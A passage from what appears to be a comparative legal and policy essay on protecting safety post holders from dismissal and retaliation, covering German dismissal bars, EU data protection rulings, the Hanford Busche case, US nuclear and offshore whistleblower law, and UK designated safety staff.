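Employers object that a direct line makes people less open with each other. An engineer with a vague worry about a bracket may not mention it to a post holder who might report it to the FAA. Managers may put less in writing. The company then loses the chance to fix small problems early, and the post holder hears about fewer of them.

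The panel on Boeing found that FAA staff, who were often on good terms with members of Boeing's ODA unit, had asked some of them about matters outside their delegated work, such as the company's control of its suppliers. Colleagues who suspect that an inspector is also the regulator's informant have a reason to be guarded. The panel recommended that the FAA stop pressing unit members for this information. Under the 2024 policy, FAA staff are to take questions about a company's programmes and schedules to the ODA administrator instead.

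The NRC accepts part of the objection too. It encourages workers to raise concerns with their employer first, because the employer is responsible for safety and can usually fix a problem faster. Most people seem to prefer this. Boeing employees told the panel they would rather go to their manager than use any formal reporting system.

But the panel could not verify that Boeing recorded and resolved the concerns that managers heard. A manager may forget a concern or have a reason to bury it. De Luis argued that more people should see each problem, so that no one person could suppress it. He favoured the Aviation Safety Action Programs that many airlines run jointly with their unions and the FAA. A mechanic who is unsure whether he fitted the locking pins on a panel can report it without being fired for the mistake, and both the FAA and management see the report. American Airlines told the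 panel that its programme had worked very well. Boeing had one with its machinists' union in Washington state, and the panel recommended extending such programmes to all Boeing sites.

American Airlines was describing its own programme, so its praise is limited evidence, but it suggests that people will talk openly in front of a regulator if they trust it not to punish honest mistakes. The objection is strongest against a duty to report every doubt, which would make each conversation with a post holder risky. It is much weaker against a duty to report pressure or an overridden refusal, because by then the post holder has already told the company what is wrong and the company has decided to go ahead anyway.

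## Restricting removal from the post before it happens

An employer can remove a post holder within hours, while a regulator may take months to answer the post holder's report. Rules on removal require the employer to notify or persuade someone else first. They need to cover both dismissal and reassignment to another job, because either one leaves the decision about the disputed batch or aircraft to someone else.

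### From no restriction to a dismissal bar

| Restriction | What the employer must do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follow ordinary employment law | Quality control unit (US); certifying staff (EU); person with ultimate work authority offshore (US) |
| Notice to the regulator | Report the change, sometimes only afterwards | Airline director of safety and chief inspector (US); Qualified Person (EU directive) |
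| Acceptance of the successor | Wait until the regulator accepts the replacement | Radiation safety officer (US, permanent replacement); ODA unit member (US); Qualified Person (UK) |
| Board consent | Persuade the directors | Head of risk management at an EU bank |
| Dismissal bar | Have grounds serious enough for dismissal without notice | Radiation protection officer and major-accident officer (Germany) |

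An EU maintenance company authorises its own certifying staff and can withdraw that authorisation. An engineer who loses it keeps the state licence but can no longer release aircraft for that company. US airlines must tell the FAA within ten days of changing their director of safety or chief inspector, or of either post falling vacant.

Under Article 46 of the EU medicines directive, a manufacturer must notify the regulator before changing its Qualified Person (QP), but if it replaces the QP unexpectedly, it need only report this immediately. A sudden dismissal is almost always unexpected, so the employer can dismiss the QP first and report it the next day, without mentioning any batch the QP had refused. A drafter could make the notice much more useful by requiring the employer to list the QP's refusals over the past year and the regulator to interview the departing QP.

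Requiring a regulator to accept the successor protects the public from an unqualified replacement. It helps the outgoing post holder only indirectly, by making dismissal disruptive for some employers. A manufacturer that dismisses its only QP cannot release anything until the regulator accepts another, whereas a manufacturer with three can continue with the other two while it seeks a replacement. An American hospital can avoid the delay even if it has only one radiation safety officer, by appointing a temporary one.

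EU banking law forbids a bank to remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the directors who supervise its executives. None of the main rules in the four industries requires board consent. Board consent protects a senior person from a chief executive acting alone, but not from directors who also want the product released.

Elected safety representatives fall outside this scale because the workforce appoints them. The employer cannot revoke the appointment, but it may be able to end it indirectly by transferring the representative to another platform.

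### The German dismissal bar

German law requires many employers to appoint officers for particular hazards, and it protects some of these officers from dismissal. Hospitals, laboratories and nuclear plants that work with radiation need radiation protection officers. Chemical plants and other sites where a serious accident could happen may need a major-accident officer to advise the operator on preventing one.

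Under section 70(6) of Germany's Radiation Protection Act, an employer may not obstruct radiation protection officers in their duties or disadvantage them for carrying out those duties. It may dismiss an officer it employs only if the facts would entitle it to do so without notice for an important reason. If the employer ends the officer's appointment, the same limit on dismissal applies for another year. The dismissal rules took effect at the end of 2018. Section 58 of the Federal Immission Control Act, the country's main law on industrial pollution, similarly protects pollution control officers, and section 58d extends that protection to major-accident officers.

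Under the German Civil Code, an "important reason" exists only if, given the interests of both sides, the employer cannot reasonably be expected to keep the person even until an ordinary notice period ends. The employer also has to act within two weeks of learning the facts. Theft or falsified measurements would often be enough, but slow work or an abrasive manner normally would not.

A dismissal that breaks the bar is void, so the contract continues and the employer owes the salary. But the officer has to challenge it in a labour court within three weeks. While the case runs, the employer can usually keep the officer away from work and appoint someone else, so the bar protects the officer's job much better than it protects the officer's decision.

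An employer who only wants a different decision may be able to revoke the officer's appointment instead of dismissing them, and neither act lists the grounds on which an employer may do so. Suppose a radiation protection officer stops treatment at a hospital in March, and the hospital revokes the appointment in April. The hospital must inform the authority, and the officer keeps the job and the salary but loses authority over the treatment room. The revocation would be unlawful if the stoppage was the reason for it, but the officer would generally have to prove that, and the hospital would probably call it a change of responsibilities. From April of the next year, the hospital could dismiss the former officer on ordinary grounds.

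In 1992 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest labour court, held that the extra year of protection does not cover a pollution control officer who gives up the post voluntarily, unless the employer's conduct prompted the decision. An officer under pressure is therefore safer leaving the employer to revoke the appointment than resigning.

The posts with this protection are not the most powerful. A major-accident officer mainly advises, unless the operator chooses to delegate emergency decisions. The employer defines a radiation protection officer's powers in writing and can define them narrowly. But if the employer rejects the officer's proposal for correcting a defect, it must explain why in writing and send the authority a copy. The authority may therefore already know about the dispute when it hears that the officer has lost the post.

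### Nuclear safety officers and Qualified Persons

German nuclear plants must also appoint a nuclear safety officer, whose work includes evaluating incidents and checking that the plant reports them. The ordinance that creates the post contains no bar on dismissing the officer, although the plant's radiation protection officers have one.

The German Medicines Act has no dismissal bar for the QP either. It requires the same notice of a change as the EU directive, but otherwise the QP relies on general employment law. In all but the smallest workplaces, that law requires an employer to justify dismissing anyone who has worked there for more than six months, and a reorganisation can be a sufficient reason. The QP therefore has less protection from dismissal than an officer who may only give advice, despite holding a veto.

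In Germany, an employer needs the works council's consent to appoint an employed company doctor or occupational safety specialist, or to remove one from the post. The radiation and pollution laws largely leave such removal to the employer. The consent model would also suit a QP, but the council represents employees and may be reluctant to defend a QP whose refusals threaten their jobs.

### What the data protection cases allow

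Courts have tested removal rules most thoroughly for data protection officers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint one to advise on the law and monitor compliance. Under Article 38(3), an employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing these tasks. German law also bars the dismissal of officers whom an organisation is legally required to appoint, and protects them for a further year. It forbids revoking their appointment without an important reason, a restriction missing from the radiation and pollution laws.

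Leistritz, a German engineering company, hired a head of legal affairs in January 2018 and made that person data protection officer in February. It gave the officer notice in July, just under six months into the job, because it was outsourcing its legal and data protection work. General dismissal protection had not yet begun, so the case depended on Germany's special bar on dismissing data protection officers. Leistritz argued that Germany could not protect an officer from a dismissal unrelated to data protection.

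The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *Leistritz* (C-534/20) in June 2022. It reasoned that the GDPR protects the officer's independence and does not regulate employment contracts in general, so countries can add stronger protection, even against dismissals unrelated to the officer's tasks. But the added protection must not undermine the GDPR's aims, such as by forcing an employer to keep an officer who no longer has the necessary professional qualities or does not perform the tasks properly. In August 2022, the Federal Labour Court held that the dismissal was void.

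In *X-FAB* (C-453/21), decided in February 2023, the chipmaker X-FAB Dresden had removed the chair of its works council from the post of data protection officer without ending the employment contract. The Court again allowed the German rule that an employer needs an important reason, on the same condition. It also explained that another role creates a conflict of interest when it involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court held that chairing the works council was incompatible with the post and upheld the removal.

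These rulings suggest that an EU country could bar employers from dismissing QPs, because the medicines directive does not regulate QPs' employment contracts either. No court appears to have decided the point. The bar would need an exception for a QP who no longer met the directive's requirements. It would also need a separate rule against revoking the appointment, because an employer could otherwise take the QP's name off the licence without dismissing them.

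### Donna Busche at Hanford

The US Department of Energy hired Bechtel to build a plant at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state to turn radioactive waste stored there into glass. From March 2009, Bechtel's subcontractor URS employed Donna Busche as manager of environmental and nuclear safety, a post that the plant's contract listed among its "key personnel".

*'Ground zero' for whistleblowing?* (Bernton, 2019) gives Busche's account of the dispute. In 2010 she saw a senior colleague's lists of unresolved design problems. The colleague, Walter Tamosaitis, later brought his own retaliation claim. One problem could have let hydrogen and plutonium build up and cause an explosion. Busche believed the law obliged her to investigate, but investigating could have cost the contractors millions of dollars in payments for finishing tasks on time. She says URS officials told her not to. That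 October she testified before the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that oversees safety at the department's nuclear sites, and she says the harassment then increased.

In July 2011 a consultant working for URS interviewed her. She says the company presented the interview as a team-building exercise. In notes that came out in litigation, the consultant warned that another whistleblowing incident could be a "disaster for URS!" and concluded that she "must not work at Hanford". The notes support her claim that the company saw her disclosures as a threat. But the consultant wrote them more than two and a half years before her dismissal, and they do not show why URS dismissed her.

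Busche filed two retaliation complaints with the Department of Labor. After more than a year without action on a complaint, she sued both companies while still working at the plant. She accused them of viewing her "as a roadblock to meeting deadlines", according to ExchangeMonitor's *URS Official at Hanford Vit Plant Files Lawsuit Alleging Retaliation* (2014).

On 18 February 2014, URS dismissed her. She said officials told her it was for "unprofessional conduct" and gave no details (Schneider and Nartker, 2014, *URS Terminates WTP Safety Manager Who Alleged Retaliation*). URS said the reasons were unrelated to her "purported concerns".

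Three weeks later, James Taylor, a senior vice president at URS, gave more detail under oath at a hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Whistleblower Retaliation at the Hanford Nuclear Site* (2014). He testified that employees had complained about Busche's conduct through the company's employee concerns programme, that URS had investigated and confirmed the complaints, and that he had decided to dismiss her about eight weeks into his job. He denied that the dismissal was retaliation. He did not say what she had done, citing her privacy and the litigation.

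### What the "key personnel" listing did

Bechtel's contract required the department's approval for changes to key personnel. Senator Claire McCaskill, who chaired the hearing, said URS therefore could not have dismissed Busche without approval. Bechtel and URS replied that they did not need approval to dismiss an employee for cause. Schneider and Nartker reported that the contract did not specifically address a subcontractor's dismissal of someone in a key personnel post. The two safety officials the department sent to the hearing did not know what the contract required.

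The listing did have some effect. Taylor said he had told his counterpart at the department about the allegations before the dismissal, partly because Busche was a key person and a whistleblower. He did not say that URS had confirmed them or was about to dismiss her, and nobody asked the department to judge them before URS acted. The department learned of the dismissal afterwards, and Bechtel sent it a letter changing the list of key personnel.

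The department's standard clause has since become clearer but no stronger. Under *952.215-70 Key personnel* (2024), a contractor needs written approval before removing a listed person. But it may remove the person immediately if necessary to maintain standards of competency, conduct and integrity, provided it notifies the department before or at the same time. An earlier version, reproduced in FindLaw's *48.952.215-70 Key Personnel*, contained a similar exception. If that clause had governed Busche's post, URS could have relied on the exception by giving the reason it gave her.

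In March 2014 the Department of Energy asked its inspector general to review the dismissal. According to the Office of Inspector General's *Issues Pertaining to the Termination of Ms. Donna Busche* (2014), Bechtel withheld 235 documents and URS 4,305, mostly or partly on grounds of legal privilege. Their contracts required them to produce even privileged documents for audit, but the companies' lawyers considered those clauses unenforceable when litigation was likely. URS eventually offered some of the documents, but the inspector general could not complete the review and gave no opinion. The Center for Public Integrity's *Energy Department inspector blocked from probing dismissal of Hanford engineer* reported that the withheld documents included emails mentioning Busche from just before her dismissal. Bechtel (2014) replied that it had offered access on terms that preserved legal privilege,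 and that URS alone had decided to dismiss her.

At Hanford, URS withheld evidence, which prevented any finding against the company. Under a German-style bar on removal, URS would have had to prove serious misconduct to a court, and it would probably have lost if it had withheld the same evidence.

Busche moved to drop her retaliation lawsuit in May 2014, temporarily according to Cascade PBS (2018). There appears to be no public ruling on whether URS retaliated. She also joined Tamosaitis and a former department official in a separate suit accusing the contractors of defrauding the government. In November 2016 Bechtel and the company that had acquired URS agreed to pay $125 million to settle it. The allegations concerned substandard nuclear work and illegal lobbying, and the companies denied wrongdoing (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Washington, *BNI and URS to Pay $125 Million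 Resolving Alleged False Claims*).

The three whistleblowers could expect 15% to 25% of the settlement under federal law, or $18.75 million to $31.25 million, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *Book Set to Close on WTP Whistleblower Case* (2017). Their actual shares remained private. The settlement was a good financial outcome for Busche, but it did not return her to the post. The suit also depended on the government having paid for the work, so a safety manager at a private company with no government contract could not have brought one like it.

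McCaskill suggested at the hearing that a contractor who dismisses a key person without informing the department should pay its own legal costs. The government can reimburse those costs under contracts like Bechtel's, so losing reimbursement would be a real penalty. But an employer could avoid it just by telling the department about the dismissal. A stronger version would apply whenever the contractor dismissed a key person without written approval, whatever reason it gave.

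### The costs of a bar

The most serious drawback is that an incompetent post holder may be hard to remove. A radiation protection officer who misreads dose records may endanger patients without giving grounds for immediate dismissal. German law partly addresses this by letting the authority declare that an officer with too little expertise no longer counts as a radiation protection officer. The employer can also revoke the appointment and give the person other work. If the salary is €80,000, keeping the person for the protected year costs at least that much, but the hospital can have a competent officer in the meantime.

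A bar on removal also protects an officer who never refuses anything, and it gives the employer even more reason to choose someone compliant, because the appointment will be hard to reverse. The regulator therefore needs its own power to remove a post holder. It should use that power only after hearing from both sides and checking whether the employer's complaint follows a refusal.

Reorganisations are harder to judge. Companies close laboratories and merge departments for honest reasons, and a strict bar can leave them paying someone with no work to do. But an employer can abolish a post on paper while a contractor continues the same work. The Federal Labour Court held in 2011 that an employer's wish to use an external data protection officer was not, by itself, an important reason to remove the internal one. In 2019 it accepted that the bar ends when a company shrinks below the size at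 which it must appoint an officer, although the extra year of protection then begins. A drafter could use the same distinction, allowing dismissal when the regulated activity ends but not when someone else takes over the decisions.

Employers may also respond by filling the legally required post with an outside consultant instead of an employee. The bar on dismissing employees does not cover consultants, and the employer can let a consultant's contract expire. In 2010 German data protection authorities recommended contracts of at least four years for external data protection officers, with one or two years for a first contract. A safety law could make similar minimum terms compulsory and require the employer to explain any decision not to renew.

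Delay hurts both sides. Leistritz waited more than four years to learn that its dismissal was void, and X-FAB waited five and a half to learn that its removal was valid. French law avoids some of this delay for occupational physicians, the doctors who monitor employees' health at work, by requiring a labour inspector to authorise their dismissal in advance.

An outside body could have 15 working days to approve or reject a removal from a safety post, and would have to hear the post holder and see the employer's documents. The employer would also need the body's approval to transfer the post holder out of the post within a year of a refusal. If the employer alleged that the post holder had been violent or had falsified records, it could suspend them immediately on full pay, but their refusal would stand during the suspension.

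## Checking which refusals the anti-retaliation laws cover

Few post holders outside Germany have a dismissal bar. Most rely instead on anti-retaliation laws, which let them bring a claim after the employer has punished them. These laws protect only certain acts by certain people, so a post holder who had good reasons to refuse can still lose the claim because the law doesn't cover the refusal.

A drafter can check whether any anti-retaliation law covers the employer, the worker, the act and the recipient of the concern, since a gap in any one of these is usually enough to defeat a claim. The worker may be employed by a contractor, the act may be a refusal rather than a report, and most post holders tell a manager long before they tell a regulator.

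| Where the post holder works | Employers and people covered | Refusing | Telling a manager | Telling the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines and aircraft manufacturers | Employees of companies with FAA certificates, and of their contractors | Not listed, but some rulings protect it | Yes | Yes |
| US nuclear plants | Employees of licence holders and their contractors | Yes, if the practice is unlawful and the employee has told the employer so | Yes | Yes |
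| US drug manufacturers | No dedicated federal law | No | No | No |
| US offshore vessels | Anyone working on a US-flagged or US-owned vessel | Yes, if serious injury is likely and the employer has not corrected the danger | Not for safety violations | Yes |
| US offshore fixed platforms | No dedicated federal law | No | Doubtful | Partly, under environmental laws |
| EU, all four industries | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
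| UK, all four industries | Employees with safety duties, and workers who make disclosures | Yes, for workplace safety duties and serious danger | Yes | Yes |

An anti-retaliation law may not cover the company whose staff sign for the product. The main American aviation retaliation law, AIR21, originally covered only airlines and their contractors, so an inspector at a manufacturer had to show that the manufacturer was an airline's contractor. In a 2015 case listed in the Department of Labor's *Federal Court Whistleblower Decisions*, the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier, which carried no passengers, went to court to stop the department from hearing a dismissed employee's complaint about flight safety. It argued that the department was applying the law outside the United States. Congress extended AIR21 to manufacturers with FAA certificates in December 2020, in the same act that banned interference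 with ODA unit members.

AIR21 protects employees who give the employer or the government information about a suspected safety violation. It does not mention refusals, although the Department of Labor has accepted that it protects some of them. An ODA unit member who leaves a form unsigned without explanation is therefore taking a legal risk. A two-line note identifying the fault and the rule it appears to break would make the refusal a report, which the law clearly covers.

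### When refusing is part of the job

Employers can also argue that post holders, unlike ordinary whistleblowers, are only doing their job when they report a fault such as a bad weld. This argument has some merit. If every defect report were legally protected, an inspector who writes ten a week would always have a recent one to cite, and any later dismissal could lead to a lawsuit. But if reports made as part of the job were not protected, the law would protect other employees who report faults but not the inspectors responsible for finding them.

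In 1984, American courts split over whether the law protected employees who reported safety problems only to their employer, in two cases about nuclear quality inspectors. The law at the time protected employees who had started, testified in or assisted a proceeding under the nuclear safety statutes, but it did not mention reports to an employer.

The inspector in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* worked for a contractor installing heating and ventilation at a nuclear plant under construction in Washington state. He raised quality problems with the company and lost his job in a round of layoffs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the law protected internal complaints. It reasoned that quality inspectors have a duty to enforce the NRC's rules, so everything they do in the job is in a real sense part of an NRC proceeding. The NRC cannot check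 every weld itself, so the system fails if inspectors are afraid to record what they find.

Charles Atchison inspected work for the contractor Brown & Root at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. The company dismissed him after he filed internal reports of work that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Labor ruled in his favour, but in *Brown & Root v. Donovan* the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned that ruling. The court read the word "proceeding" more literally and held that the law protected only employees who had been in contact with a government body, so it did not protect Atchison for reports made to his employer.

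The Fifth Circuit's reading was closer to the words of the statute, but it had a perverse result. It protected a Texas inspector who skipped the plant's own procedure and telephoned the NRC, but not one who followed the procedure. Although the employer won, the ruling offered little to employers who wanted to hear about problems first. In 1985 the Tenth Circuit sided with the Ninth in a case from a Kansas plant, and for several more years an inspector's rights depended on where the reactor was.

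The Energy Policy Act of 1992 amended the nuclear law to protect employees who notify their employer of an alleged violation. It also protected employees who refuse to take part in a practice that the nuclear statutes make unlawful, provided they have identified the illegality to the employer.

The second addition leaves a gap when an inspector refuses to accept a pump because the test readings look odd, but cannot yet say which requirement it fails. Good inspection often involves such refusals, yet the inspector has not identified anything unlawful. The first addition may help if the inspector also reports a suspected violation. A post holder whose duty is to withhold approval until satisfied needs a law that protects refusals based on doubt as well as those based on an alleged violation.

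The job-duties argument has survived in other areas. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect public employees from discipline for statements they make as part of their official duties. Badesha points out in *Whistleblower Protections for Oil and Gas Workers* that a suitable whistleblower statute can still protect them. Several courts applied similar reasoning to the False Claims Act, holding that compliance staff who reported fraud internally had to make clear that they were going beyond their usual work, because the employer would otherwise have no reason to see the report as a step towards a lawsuit. Congress widened the Act in 2009 and 2010 to cover other efforts to stop a fraud.

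In *Lippman v. Ethicon* (2015), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the state's whistleblower law protects "watchdog" employees on the same terms as anyone else, and that they need not first exhaust every internal channel. Joel Lippman was a senior medical officer at a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made surgical devices, and his job included judging whether products were safe. He pressed for recalls, and the company dismissed him, citing a relationship with a subordinate. The trial judge had thrown out his claim because he had only been doing his job. The ruling matters because New Jersey has many drug and device companies, but it binds no other state.

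Congress now has standard wording that prevents this dispute, and any drafter can copy it. Its 2008 consumer product law and 2011 food safety law protect employees whether they acted on their own initiative or "in the ordinary course" of their duties. That wording would have spared Atchison the argument over whether his job was the reason he lacked protection.

### The UK rule for designated safety staff

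In Britain, section 100(1)(a) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason for it was that the employee carried out, or proposed to carry out, health and safety activities the employer had designated them to do. The employee is protected because of this safety duty, and need not have disclosed anything or shown that the employer broke a law.

An employer can still argue that it objected to how the work was done, not to the work itself. That was the issue in *Sinclair v Trackwork*. Trackwork, a railway maintenance company, gave Sinclair, a track maintenance supervisor, the task of introducing a new safety procedure but did not tell his colleagues that this was his responsibility. They complained about what he was doing, relations became strained, and the company dismissed him because of the friction. The first tribunal rejected his claim because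 it found that the company had dismissed him for the upset among the workforce, not for the safety activities.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed that decision and held that the dismissal was automatically unfair. The tribunal reasoned that people often resent safety work because it slows them down or exposes their mistakes. If an employer could rely on that resentment as a separate reason for dismissal, employees would lose the protection when they most needed it. An employee can lose the protection by acting in a way that is wholly unreasonable, malicious or irrelevant to the task, but ordinary tactlessness is not enough.

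This may be the most useful ruling in British law for a post holder, because refusals usually cause friction. But the same argument has worked for an employer under the whistleblowing provisions. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the bank's head of financial audit had criticised a legal document in a draft report, and the head of legal took offence at how the auditor had questioned her competence. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the bank had dismissed the auditor for that personal criticism, not for what she had disclosed. She won an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal but not the stronger whistleblowing claim. Section 100 protects an activity rather than a disclosure, and an activity is harder to separate from the way someone carries it out.

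Section 100 concerns risks to health and safety at work, which seriously limits its use for some of the posts in this comparison. It suits a radiation safety officer or an offshore safety adviser. A Qualified Person (QP) who rejects a contaminated batch is protecting patients, who are not at work in the factory, so the QP probably has to rely on the whistleblowing provisions and face the argument that succeeded against Kong. An engineer who refuses to release an airliner falls between these cases, because the crew are at work but the passengers are not. Parliament could close the gap by deleting the words "at work" for anyone who holds a statutory safety post.

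### The American offshore gap

Most deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico takes place on the Outer Continental Shelf, the federally controlled seabed beyond state waters. No federal whistleblower law specifically protects workers on the shelf's fixed platforms. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, handles most federal retaliation complaints. Officials and legislators have known about the lack of protection since at least June 2010, two months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, when the head of OSHA told Congress that the agency had no regulatory or enforcement authority over rigs and platforms on the shelf.

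On 30 July 2010 the House of Representatives voted 315 to 93 to pass a bill protecting offshore workers, with 68 Republicans in favour. President Obama supported the bill in *Statement of Administration Policy*, arguing that no federal law adequately protected offshore workers who reported health and safety hazards.

The *Offshore Oil and Gas Worker Whistleblower Protection Act of 2010* (2010), as printed in the Congressional Record, was a good bill when judged by the four questions. It defined employers to include contractors and subcontractors, and it covered reports to the employer as well as to government officials. It protected anyone who refused a task or used stop-work authority in the good-faith belief that the work could injure someone or cause an oil spill. It also protected acts in the ordinary course of an employee's duties, so an inspector would not have had to relitigate the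 issue in *Brown & Root*.

A drafting error in the bill as introduced shows how easily a law can fail to protect refusals. The bill listed protected acts in seven paragraphs, (A) to (G), and paragraph (G) covered dangerous work and stop-work authority. But the Labor Department could find a violation only if an act in paragraphs (A) to (F) had contributed to the punishment. Read literally, the bill forbade employers to punish a driller for stopping a job but did not let the department rule that they had done so. The House adopted an amendment before the vote that may have corrected the error.

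The Senate never passed the bill. Members of the House introduced successors in 2011, 2013 and 2015, and Representative Mark DeSaulnier, a California Democrat, introduced others in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2023. ProPublica lists most of these bills and their referral to committee. The *Offshore Oil and Gas Worker Whistleblower Protection Act* of 2023 still contained the job-duties wording.

On 27 July 2026, more than 16 years after the blowout, DeSaulnier tried again to close the gap with H.R. 9947, according to the U.S. Congress' *Offshore Oil and Gas Worker Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). The bill would cover contractors, reports of unsafe conditions and refusals under stop-work authority. PolicyRisk's *Offshore Oil and Gas Worker Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no cosponsors. The House has referred the bill to the Committee on Education and Workforce (PolicySoup's *Offshore Oil and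 Gas Worker Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026)). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### The Seaman's Protection Act

A federal law protects some offshore workers. OSHA's *Seaman's Protection Act, 46 U.S.C. §2114 (SPA)* describes a ban on punishing a seaman who reports a suspected violation of maritime safety law to the Coast Guard or another federal agency. The law also protects a seaman who refuses a task for fear of serious injury, but only if a reasonable person would see a real danger and the seaman has already asked the employer to correct it, without success.

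The act does not protect a seaman who reports a safety violation only to the ship's owner. It does protect one who reports sexual harassment to the owner, so Congress could have covered safety reports to the owner too. A driller on a floating rig who tells the manager, but not the Coast Guard, about a leaking valve may have no claim.

Which law applies also depends on where the person works and on what kind of structure. Courts do not treat a fixed platform as a vessel, so its workers are not seamen. A mobile drilling rig can count as a vessel, but according to OSHA's *Filing Whistleblower Complaints under the Seaman's Protection Act*, the act covers only vessels that are US-flagged or owned by US citizens. The Deepwater Horizon flew the flag of the Marshall Islands and belonged to a Swiss subsidiary of Transocean, so it is doubtful that its crew would have qualified even under today's version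 of the act.

### Steve English's claim

Steve English's case shows how the gap affects someone with a safety function. He worked for the contractor Wood Group as an instrument technician on a platform operated by W&T Offshore. His main duties included inspecting the platform and completing monthly compliance reports for BSEE, the offshore regulator. By his account, he found in October 2013 that the fire and gas safety system was not fully working. He also found that a valve due for inspection that month went unchecked until January. He told his supervisor, W&T and BSEE, and BSEE investigated and tested the system. His supervisor then told him he was no longer welcome on any W&T platform.

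The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana assumed that those allegations were true and dismissed *English v. Wood Group PSN, Inc.* in 2015 without a trial. Federal law offered no whistleblower claim, so the court applied the law of Louisiana, the nearest state, as the offshore statute requires. Louisiana's whistleblower law, as its courts interpret it, protects an employee only if the employer broke a state law. English had reported breaches of federal rules on a federal seabed, where it is hard to imagine an employer breaking state law.

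English also lost because the court held that only a company that pays the employee counts as the employer. W&T ran the platform and allegedly barred him from it, but Wood Group paid his wages. The judge expressed sympathy and wrote that the case "illustrates the need for legislative action". English had no claim under the statute even though he had the right job, reported the right kind of fault and told both his managers and the regulator.

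The payroll rule matters a great deal offshore. On the Deepwater Horizon, 118 of the 126 people were contractors, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016), which investigates industrial accidents but cannot make rules.

Environmental laws such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act also ban retaliation, and the CSB thought they might help some offshore workers. They cover pollution better than danger to the crew. Their wording also resembles that of the old nuclear law, and the Fifth Circuit hears most appeals from the Gulf coast, so a worker who reported a leak only to a manager could face the same argument that defeated Atchison.

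### The recommendation that the CSB withdrew

In April 2016 the CSB recommended that the Department of the Interior, which oversees BSEE, write rules to protect offshore workers. The rules were to provide for elected safety representatives and "a specific and effective process" for workers to seek redress for retaliation, including after they had used stop-work authority. The CSB had found that BSEE's stop-work rule made stopping dangerous work a "responsibility", so a worker could be punished for stopping the job, or blamed after an accident for not stopping it.

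To show that the fear was real, the CSB cited BSEE's investigation of a November 2012 explosion on a Black Elk Energy platform, where all 24 people on board worked for contractors. The CSB wrote that fear of losing their jobs had kept them from stopping work. *Position Statement on CSB Notation Item 2018-02* (Engler, 2017) describes the same evidence more cautiously. Before the welding began, one worker asked whether the others smelled gas, and the investigators found no sign that anyone answered or stopped the job. Several employees said they worried about being sent home if they kept complaining. Fear is therefore a plausible reason for their silence at that moment, but the evidence does not prove it.

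BSEE declined to act. In a March 2017 letter, it told the CSB that it did not believe the offshore statute gave it the authority, and that the Labor Department usually handled retaliation. In June, a BSEE official added that action was unlikely in the near future given other priorities, according to emails that Hilzenrath obtained for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, and reported in *Whistleblowing Could Leave Oil Rig Workers at Risk* (2017).

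CSB staff then proposed closing the recommendation. The board's chair, Vanessa Allen Sutherland, called worker protection "a really good idea" but saw no point in pressing an agency that said it lacked the power. She also doubted that the investigation had linked the missing protection closely enough to the causes of the blowout. On 14 November 2017 the board voted to withdraw the whole recommendation, with board member Rick Engler dissenting. The board explained in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017) that it had most likely addressed the recommendation to the wrong recipient, and promised other action to meet the recommendation's intent.

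BSEE had a reasonable legal point, because an agency cannot normally create a right to reinstatement and damages unless Congress has authorised it to. But BSEE referred the problem to the Labor Department, which had told Congress seven years earlier that OSHA had no authority on the shelf. ISHN's *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations* criticises Sutherland for seeming to assume that OSHA already had powers the unpassed bill would have given it.

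In his dissent, Engler proposed adding one sentence asking the Secretary of the Interior to seek authority from Congress if the department needed it. The CSB had used similar wording in three other recommendations from the same investigation. DeSaulnier also asked the board to redirect the recommendation to Congress. Either change would have answered BSEE's objection and kept an official request on the record. Engler complained that BSEE had relied on a legal opinion it did not share with the CSB. He also conceded that some evidence pointed to a healthy safety culture on the Deepwater Horizon.

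The board also accepted that BSEE could ensure operators' safety programmes addressed protection for whistleblowers. So BSEE could, without a new statute, require each operator to record what happened to the job and pay of anyone who stopped work. Inspectors could then check those records, although the requirement would not give a dismissed worker a legal claim.

### The North Sea after Piper Alpha

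Britain dealt with the same problem much faster. Regulations of 1989 gave offshore workers, including contractors, the right to elect safety representatives. Lord Cullen's 1990 report on Piper Alpha recommended legal protection against victimisation for these representatives, and Parliament passed the Offshore Safety (Protection Against Victimisation) Act in 1992. A year later it replaced that act with a general law for all workplaces, which now forms part of the Employment Rights Act. A representative who is dismissed for performing the role can therefore claim automatic unfair dismissal, as Sinclair did for his designated duties.

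The regulations also state that representatives have no duty to use their powers. This removes the American worker's dilemma, because a representative who misjudges a danger has not broken a legal obligation to stop the job.

Legal protection in Britain has not removed workers' fear of retaliation. In 2009, British inspectors interviewed 150 staff on Transocean's rigs and reported bullying, intimidation and a widespread belief that anyone involved in an accident would be punished. In a 2016 survey of 700 North Sea workers by the union Unite, 38.5% said they had at some point been unable to report an incident for fear of victimisation. The survey may overstate the problem because a union ran it during a wave of job cuts, and Engler, who cites both findings, knew of no comparable American survey. The findings suggest that a right to sue is only part of what makes people willing to speak up.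 Still, a North Sea representative who loses the job for speaking up has a legal claim, which English did not have.

### Cheryl Eckard and the gap in American drug law

American drug manufacturing has a similar gap, and Cheryl Eckard's case shows how a quality manager can get around it. In 2002 GSK sent her to lead a team of quality experts at its Cidra plant after the US Food and Drug Administration issued a warning letter. She found problems serious enough that she urged the company to stop shipping the plant's products, suspend production and notify the agency. GSK kept shipping and dismissed her the following year.

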